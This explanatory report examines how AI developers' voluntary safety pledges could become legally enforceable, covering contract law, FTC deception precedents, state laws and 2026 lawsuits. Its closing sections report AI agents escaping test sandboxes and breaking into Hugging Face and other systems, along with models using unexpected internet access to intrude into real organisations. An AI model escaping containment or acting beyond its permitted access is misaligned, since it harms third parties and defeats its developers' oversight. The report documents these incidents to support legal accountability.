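# Turning AI developers' voluntary safety pledges into legally enforceable obligations

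## What have AI developers promised, and why are the promises not binding as they stand?

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that a company makes without any law requiring it. Since 2023, the companies building the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, publish results, protect their systems from theft and, in extreme cases, not release a model. A company that breaks one of these promises may get bad press, but the promise alone gives almost nobody a right to enforce it. Whether the company also ends up in court depends on law outside the promise, such as a consumer-protection statute or an agreement with a regulator.

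AI governance still relies heavily on voluntary pledges. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. They also found that most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of the practices into law. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. He judged the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but included them because they are what is actually in operation for the most capable systems.

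### Three kinds of pledge

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. One of the more concrete commitments in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to publish a report on every significant new model the companies release. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

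The full text also limits promises about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every flagship model since then, but if it means the day of release, they cover only a model that takes the overall lead. This limit is missing from the fact sheet issued the same day, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). There, the companies commit to testing their AI systems before release. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) also gave them some leeway, because how they handle risk under each commitment depends on what the particular system can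 do.

Testing is another of the eight commitments, but the research organisation GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming in its tests, release the model anyway and still have kept its commitment.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments by sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance (paragraph IV, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise in the British government's press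 release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In such a framework, a developer explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. OpenAI already had one, the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if, with safeguards in place, it scored "medium" or lower on the company's own scale of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the framework as part of the company's progress on the Seoul pledges and on those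 from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework, as other developers have rewritten theirs.

### Why a public promise is usually not a contract

Contract law mostly does not help enforce these promises. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters, the Civil Code's *Section 1550* (2023) requires a contract to have parties capable of contracting, their consent, a lawful object and "consideration", meaning something each side gives in exchange for what it gets.

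A public pledge lacks the consideration a contract requires, because nobody gives the company anything in return. Even if the White House companies made their pledges to get gentler treatment from government, the administration did not promise it, and announced in the same document that it would pursue legislation. California Civil Code *§ 1558* also requires that the parties to a contract be identifiable, and a company that addresses the public at large has not made a bargain with anyone in particular.

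Vagueness is another obstacle to enforcement. Under the California Civil Code's *Sections 1595-1599* (2005), the parties must be able to ascertain what a contract requires by the time they have to perform it, and a contract is void if it has a single object that is too vague to ascertain. Quoting the earlier case *Bustamante v. Intuit*, a California appeal court said in *Farmers & Merchants Trust Co. v. Vanetik* (2019) that "there is no contract" if the terms do not let a court work out whether someone has broken them. The White House companies committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and it is hard to see what a judge would measure their conduct against.

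Courts have considered whether a similar kind of statement, the privacy policy on a company's website, is binding. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA its passengers' names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries for research on airline security. Passengers sued, citing the airline's published privacy policy. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), a federal court in North Dakota dismissed the contract claim because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, the passengers had not alleged that they ever read the policy, and they had not shown any loss from the breach. The passengers had bought tickets, so they had a closer relationship with the airline than most members of the public have with an AI developer. However, the ruling carries less weight as precedent because the passengers never answered the airline's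 argument on contract and had already tried to drop the claim.

A company can also avoid a contractual duty by including a disclaimer. A federal court in California held that Delta Air Lines owed its customers no contractual duty under its privacy policy, because the policy included a statement that it was not a contract. The law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *Do we have a contract?* that this was the first ruling on that ground, and that customers in earlier cases had lost because they could not show that they had read the policy. An AI developer is free to put the same disclaimer in its safety framework.

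One exception is that a promise to the public can become a contract when the promisor asks for something definite in return. The textbook example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893. The company had advertised £100 for anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza, and the court made it pay a customer who did. An AI company's bug bounty, which offers money for reports of flaws, can work in much the same way. A pledge not to release dangerous models falls outside the exception because the company asks for nothing in return.

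### Four tests for an enforceable promise

Contract is only one way for law to attach to a promise. Whichever way one tries, the same four questions come up:

- Duty: does any law oblige the company to do what it promised?
- Provable breach: could an outsider show, with evidence a court would accept, that the company did not do it?
- Someone entitled to sue: does a public authority have the power to bring a case, or does a private person have standing, which usually means an injury of their own?
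- Remedy: what can the court order, for example a fine, compensation or a halt to the conduct?

A promise needs to pass all four tests, because even a clear duty has little effect if nobody may sue over it or if all the evidence stays inside the company.

Take the Seoul promise not to deploy, and suppose that a signatory releases a model which outside experts believe is over the line.

The Seoul text states the companies' duty more firmly than most pledges do, using the words "commit not to". But the commitments are labelled voluntary, and no law gives the text itself legal force. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", so it could raise a threshold the week before a release without breaking its promise as written.

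A breach would be no easier to prove. The experts would have to show that the risk remaining after safeguards exceeded the company's threshold, but paragraph IV leaves that assessment to the company. Paragraph VII lets the company withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not say who should be able to do so.

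The Seoul commitments gave no one the power to enforce them, not even the two governments that announced them. A worried member of the public who has suffered no injury would normally lack standing to sue. The natural remedy would be a court order stopping the release, but a court can issue one only if some law allows it, and the Seoul text contains no penalties.

So the promise fails the first test, and adding a legal duty would not be enough to make it enforceable. The promise developers made to the White House, to publish a report with each major model, would be easier to make enforceable because anyone can check whether a report exists, though it has no legal duty behind it either.

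At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, a pledge the British government cannot enforce. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

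### How far companies have kept their word

A company can keep a promise that no court would enforce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how far the 16 White House signatories had kept theirs. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

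The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest topic was the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that a model thief would want. Companies averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The second-weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

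These figures reflect what companies disclosed at least as much as what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would score zero on security. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, although at least one company documented each of the three security indicators.

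Other scores are too high. Marking audio and images as AI-generated had the highest average of any topic, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

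The two scorers, using the same rubric, initially agreed on only 75.6% of the points, which may be the most telling figure for a lawyer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and a company's lawyers will have ample room to dispute what that wording requires.

### The legal routes

The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce the voluntary White House commitments. The FTC can act against companies that break their promises to consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. The firm thought the pledges on testing and public reporting were specific enough to act on immediately. It also conceded that most of the FTC's comparable privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges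 have ruled on the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

Consumer law is one of five main routes to making the pledges enforceable, and several can apply to the same company at once. CIO Dive reported in May 2026 that OpenAI wrote its governance framework to fit California's AI statute and has also signed the EU's code.

| Route | How a promise gains legal force | Who enforces it |
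|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | A false or broken promise can count as deceiving consumers | The FTC and state attorneys general; in some states, consumers too |
| Own-policy laws, such as California's SB 53 | The statute makes it illegal for a company to break its own published policy | Under SB 53, the California Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
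| Agreements with governments | The company accepts binding terms in a contract or a settlement | The public body that made the agreement, through a court if necessary |
| Private lawsuits | A broken promise becomes part of a claim for a loss or injury | Customers, investors, donors or others who can show standing |

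## When does breaking a safety promise count as illegal deception?

The main federal law against misleading consumers in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Act does not define "deceptive". The definition in use comes from a letter to a congressman, the *Policy Statement on Deception*, in which the FTC (1983) condensed decades of decisions into three elements:

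- A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and not only an unusually careless one.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do with regard to a product.

Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but the test has held up in court. NYIPLA (2019), an outline from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association, notes that a federal appeals court cited the test with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), and that the FTC does not have to prove actual injury. The FTC also does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer read the claim. Contract claims are harder to win, as the passengers who sued Northwest Airlines found.

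The FTC also looks at the overall impression a company creates. Under the 1983 statement, accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. This matters for AI developers because their short public assurances often rest on long technical documents full of exceptions.

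### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the late 1990s, most American websites had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy, much as most AI developers had no duty to publish a safety framework before 2026. Many published one anyway. The FTC argued that a company deceives its users if it publishes a policy and then doesn't follow it. These five cases show how the FTC applied that argument.

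| Company | What it told users | What the FTC alleged | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities (1998) | It would not share optional sign-up details, such as income, without permission | It passed them to marketers | No more misstatements; a duty to post a privacy notice |
| Eli Lilly (2002) | It had measures to keep users' information confidential | It lacked the training and checks to do so, and exposed the email addresses of 669 people on a Prozac reminder service | A security programme with yearly reviews |
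| Facebook (2012) | Users could limit their information to a chosen audience, such as friends | Apps that their friends used could still collect it | A privacy programme, outside audits for 20 years, and users' consent before overriding their settings |
| Snapchat (2014) | Messages would "disappear forever" | Recipients could save them with simple workarounds | A privacy programme, with outside monitoring for 20 years |
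| Zoom (2020) | Meetings had end-to-end encryption | Zoom kept keys that could give it access to meetings | A security programme with outside assessments |

None of the five companies paid a penalty in its first case. Two commissioners voted against the Zoom settlement partly for that reason.

The FTC's case against Eli Lilly may be the closest analogy to a broken AI safety pledge. An employee accidentally revealed every subscriber's email address in a single message to all of them. The FTC alleged that the company's statement implied it had taken reasonable precautions when it had not. By that reasoning, a developer that claims to have strong protections against theft of its models, but lacks reasonable precautions, could be in breach as soon as it makes the claim, even if no theft ever occurs.

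The claims in the Snapchat and Zoom cases were about how a product worked, so technically skilled outsiders could check them. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what a developer's internal tests found.

All five companies settled, but judges have occasionally considered the theory. In 2014, a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the FTC's deception claim against the hotel group Wyndham. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised reasonable data security, and hackers had broken into its systems three times. The ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, and Wyndham later settled too.

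### Why the order matters more than the first finding

The FTC normally settles a case through a consent order, which binds the company, typically for 20 years. Congress allows civil penalties against a company that breaks such an order, but usually not against one that breaches Section 5 for the first time. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so the total can be very large if a court counts each affected user, or each day of a continuing breach, as a separate violation.

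In the standard example, Facebook signed an order with the FTC in 2012 and paid nothing. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order by again misleading users about their control over what data friends' apps could collect. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and to have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Without the 2012 order, the FTC could not have sought a penalty on that basis.

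Until 2021, the FTC had another way to get money from a first offender. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it sue in federal court for an injunction, and for decades judges in those suits also made companies refund customers or give up their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but for a deceptive claim that breaks no specific FTC rule, it must first win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

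An AI developer that broke a safety promise for the first time would probably face an order but no fine. The order could ban false statements about safety and require a safety programme with outside assessors. Breaking another promise after that could be very expensive.

A more basic limit on the remedy is that deception law penalises a mismatch between words and conduct, which a company can end by changing either. Snapchat could have made its messages disappear or stopped saying that they did. An AI developer could likewise comply by withdrawing its promise and keeping the model on sale, unless the order also required particular safeguards.

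### Applying the test to a promise about releases

Suppose a developer writes on the page where it sells its chatbot, "We will not release a model rated High without safeguard X." "High" is the developer's own rating for a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and X is a filter that blocks such help. The developer's testers rate its next model High, but the developer releases it before the filter is ready and leaves the promise on the page.

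The representation is easy to find because it is written and quite specific. But it is a promise about the future, and a broken promise is not automatically a lie. In an ordinary fraud case, the person suing usually has to show that the promisor never intended to keep the promise. The FTC is less strict, and its 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices that earlier cases found deceptive. But most claims in the privacy cases described how a company or its product worked at the time, while "we will not release" sounds more like a plan.

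The FTC's better argument would be that the promise was misleading on the day of the release. A reasonable customer who sees it alongside the new model would conclude that the model is not rated High or that the filter is in place. Both conclusions are false, and they concern a product already on sale. This argument works only while the promise remains published. If the company had withdrawn it the day before the release, the FTC would have to challenge the change of policy itself.

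Section 5 also covers unfair practices, even those that involve no deception. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that a pest-control company acted unfairly when it raised annual fees that its contracts had fixed for life. But Orkin's customers had contracts and paid the higher bills. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, which is difficult for a disaster that has not happened.

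The next question is whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. Few customers know what "High" means, but they do not need to. Most would take the sentence to mean that the company does not sell its most dangerous models without protection, but it did. An exception on page 30 of the safety framework would probably not excuse the company.

The case becomes much harder if the testers lean towards High but the company's leadership settles on Medium. The promise is then literally true, because the company never rated the model High. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC can act on an opinion if the speaker did not honestly hold it or misrepresented its basis. The FTC would therefore need internal messages or test results showing that the leadership did not believe its own rating, and it can demand these only if it already suspects something.

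### Would a customer care about catastrophic risk?

Developers have the most room to contest materiality. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, a claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen.

The FTC would begin with an advantage because it presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a company would not advertise something its customers did not care about. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. The company can offer evidence to rebut these presumptions, and could argue that "safety" here means the safety of the person using the product.

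Past cases suggest that the FTC recognizes that people choose products for reasons other than their own convenience or safety. In 2016, it sued Volkswagen for selling diesel cars as clean when they had software that cheated emissions tests. The FTC treated the claim as one that mattered to buyers, even though the exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it, not only the buyers. It also acts against false "Made in USA" labels, though a foreign-made spanner may work just as well.

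If the presumption failed, the FTC could use a reliable consumer survey, testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more. This evidence may be easier to find among business customers, because a hospital or bank may ask about severe risks before it buys. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The buyers can also be organizations. In 2024 the FTC acted against Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, over claims about what the scanners could detect.

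The release promise would probably count as material if it appeared on a sales page. The case would be much weaker if the promise appeared only in a technical framework and no salesperson ever mentioned it.

### Promises made to someone other than customers

Developers made many of their best-known pledges to governments, at the White House and in Seoul, and write their safety frameworks largely for policymakers and researchers. The audience matters when deciding whether a broken pledge is illegal deception, although the law firm Kelley Drye thought the FTC could enforce the White House pledges anyway.

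The FTC's (2016) policy statement on advertisements that look like news articles applies only to commercial speech and cites the agency's decision in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1988) for how to identify it. In that case, a cigarette company had run an editorial-style advertisement about a study on smoking and heart disease, and said it was taking part in a scientific debate. The FTC refused to treat the format as decisive, and considered factors such as whether the text discussed a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive for publishing it.

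A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, fits these factors fairly well because it is about one product, comes out at launch and describes qualities that buyers may ask about. A chief executive's testimony to Congress about AI in general fits them poorly, and the First Amendment protects it more strongly. The Seoul commitments fall in between. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company repeated the promise to customers, for instance in a sales presentation or on a page about trust and safety.

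Whether a false statement counts as illegal deception depends partly on its audience. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), describes tests in which Anthropic's prompt told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were in fact online, and three models used the connection to get into the systems of three real organisations. The false statement was made to an AI model, so it could not have misled a consumer. For a deception case, the FTC would need a statement Anthropic made to its customers about how it isolates its tests.

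### The FTC's current approach to AI

For several years, the FTC has taken an interest in what AI companies say about risk. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the demand covered OpenAI's public statements about what its products could do and its disclosures about their risks. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with chatbots to explain, among other things, how they tell users about possible harms and how they enforce their own rules.

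The agency has since become more reluctant to police AI tools for what their users might do with them. In 2024, as part of Operation AI Comply, it brought a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Rytr had a feature for writing testimonials and reviews, and the FTC objected that customers could use it to produce fake ones. A consent order banned the company from offering such a service, but the FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC found that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5, and that the order did not benefit consumers and so placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

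The reversal does little to weaken the theory behind the privacy cases. The FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool for other people's deception, not of breaking its own promises. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its power over unfair practices. Deception cases don't require such evidence. In 2025, under the same leadership, the FTC also took action against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests showed it was 53% accurate.

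The Rytr reversal shows that the FTC can drop a consent order. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy describes Rytr as the first case under that instruction. A developer that signs an order about safety promises therefore faces penalties only as long as the FTC chooses to keep it.

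In July 2026, the FTC issued a draft policy statement that would extend its deception theory to companies that steer an AI system's answers towards aims users do not expect, such as an ideological agenda, without telling them. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC's premise that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. On this view, a company can deceive people without promising anything, by failing to meet an expectation it knows they have. Someone might make the same argument about safety, although the FTC has not proposed that, and an adequate disclaimer would defeat it. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the draft, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and goes beyond Section 5.

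The most direct test so far is an investigation that the FTC opened in the summer of 2026 and confirmed on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). It covers companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

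Such demands come before any lawsuit, and an investigation can end without one. This investigation also may not be even-handed. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and it was the only company the FTC named as having received demands for testimony. Only the FTC can enforce a promise under Section 5, because the Act gives consumers and campaigners no right to sue.

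### State consumer-protection laws

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, often known as a "little FTC Act". Many of these laws direct courts to follow the FTC's interpretations, so the three elements from 1983 often apply in state cases too. State laws differ from the federal law mainly in who can sue and what remedies they can get.

State attorneys general can often seek civil penalties for a first breach, without an earlier order. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and Texas allows up to $10,000. In 2022, Google paid 40 states $391.5 million to settle claims that it had misled users about whether they had turned off location tracking. After *AMG*, the FTC would have struggled to get that much for a first breach.

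Consumers can also sue under most of these state laws, some of which allow double or triple damages. But they usually have to show that they suffered a loss and, in some states, that they relied on the claim.

States have already applied these laws to claims about AI. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software for summarising patients' records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 cases. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. Developers of general-purpose models also publish test results, which a state could examine in the same way.

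Federal law could still override, or preempt, some state rules. When it announced its July 2026 draft, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it, because these state laws appear to force companies to alter their models' answers. EFF disputes that the FTC can override state laws where Congress has not. Even if the FTC is right, its argument is unlikely to apply to ordinary state laws against deception, which only require companies to tell the truth about their products.

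State officials have moved faster than the FTC in 2026. A coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June, six months after sending a warning letter to five AI companies. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) lists the features under scrutiny, which are ChatGPT's agreeable tone, its memory of past chats and its techniques for keeping users engaged. The concern with these features is harm to users, so materiality is much easier to establish than for catastrophic risks. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida and California have brought their own suits.

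## What are the 2026 lawsuits over AI safety claims testing?

Between June and November 2026, two states and several nonprofits brought four lawsuits that test different ways to sue AI developers over safety. California and Florida accuse OpenAI of giving false assurances. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, is suing OpenAI under a hacking statute, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise. Four other nonprofits are suing five developers and treat the companies' own warnings about AI as true.

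No trial has tested the allegations in any of these cases. All four are in state trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, so a binding precedent would have to come from an appeal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three of the suits draw on the same incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI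 connected the intrusion to its tests.

California alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI admits that its agents broke in. The dispute is over what the company had told people beforehand and whether it is legally responsible for what the agents did.

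### California's claim that OpenAI's assurances were false

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. His office had earlier reached an agreement with OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta particularly attacks OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from breaking out and causing real damage.

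Bonta alleges that both misled customers and the public. He says OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Those facts, if true, do not quite prove deception, because a company can truthfully say that it monitors its models and still miss an escape. Bonta's case would be much stronger with documents showing that the monitoring OpenAI described did not exist at the time, or that its engineers already knew the sandbox was not secure. Without such documents, he could use the FTC's reasoning against Eli Lilly, that a company claiming to have protections implies that they are reasonable.

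The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. Only the policies OpenAI has published help Bonta, because breaking a private one deceives nobody outside the company. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. Of the four suits, this is the clearest attempt to hold a developer to its frontier safety framework.

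OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed steps the company has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Neither point answers the deception claim, because other labs' difficulties do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate and later improvements do not change what it said earlier. The improvements could still persuade a judge that an injunction is no longer necessary.

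OpenAI may have a better defence in the complaint itself. Bonta argues that the company could foresee the attack because it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could respond that, given those warnings, nobody who followed its statements would have thought its testing was free of risk.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company withheld details of all the incidents it knows about. Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents.

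### The three limbs of the Unfair Competition Law

Bonta's main legal ground is the Unfair Competition Law, or UCL, and he needs to prove only one of its three limbs:

- **Unlawful:** the practice breaks some other law. The UCL "borrows" that law and makes the breach a claim of its own, often even when the other law gives the plaintiff no right to sue.
- **Unfair:** the practice may break no specific law. California's courts have never settled on one test for consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, some look for a conflict with a policy already written into law, and some borrow the FTC's test of unfairness.
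- **Fraudulent:** the practice is likely to deceive members of the public. Despite the name, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on what it said.

The fraudulent limb fits Bonta's claims about monitoring and sandboxes best, and it closely resembles the FTC's deception test. But OpenAI can object that it was describing its research practices, not advertising ChatGPT. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to universities, and Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued it under the UCL, alleging that its statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected the statements as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about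 its own operations to potential customers in order to protect its sales.

A company's statements about how it tests its models resemble Nike's statements about how its shoes were made. But the precedent is limited because the court never decided whether Nike's statements were false. Nike settled after the US Supreme Court took up the case and then dismissed it without a decision.

California's case could decide whether a developer's account of its internal testing can deceive the public under the UCL. If an appeals court rules that it can, California prosecutors could bring similar claims over other developers' system cards and safety frameworks. If the court rules otherwise, companies could still be held to their claims about their products, but much less easily to their claims about internal testing.

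### Whether California is also using SB 53

In the caption of the complaint, Bonta cites the UCL and Civil Code section 3494, on public nuisance. He does not cite SB 53 there, the state's new statute requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can use another statute under the UCL's "unlawful" prong without naming it in the caption.

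If the case does not rely on SB 53, Bonta has chosen a harder way to prove much the same wrong. The fraudulent limb requires him to show that OpenAI's policy, or something else the company said, was likely to mislead people, whereas under SB 53 it would not matter who had read the policy.

He may have had good reasons to avoid SB 53. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, and a break-in that injured nobody may not qualify. KQED reported that the law didn't cover the incident, since developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 also covers the Preparedness Framework only to the extent that it is part of the framework OpenAI published to comply with the law.

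The choice of statute also affects the possible penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Under the UCL, Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000.

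But a judge could count deceptive statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A claim on a popular website could reach far more people than Johnson & Johnson's brochures did, though one deep in a technical report might reach few. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue for a low count.

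### Public nuisance does not depend on a promise

Bonta's other ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms the health of a whole community or a considerable number of people, or interferes with their comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court can order whoever is responsible to "abate" the nuisance, meaning remove the danger.

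Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. He says in the complaint that the company's agents have also attacked its internal systems and foreign government databases holding health information.

Withdrawing a safety promise can end a deception, but it does not make a dangerous test safer. A judge could order better containment under nuisance law even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety, so a win on nuisance alone would not show whether safety promises are enforceable.

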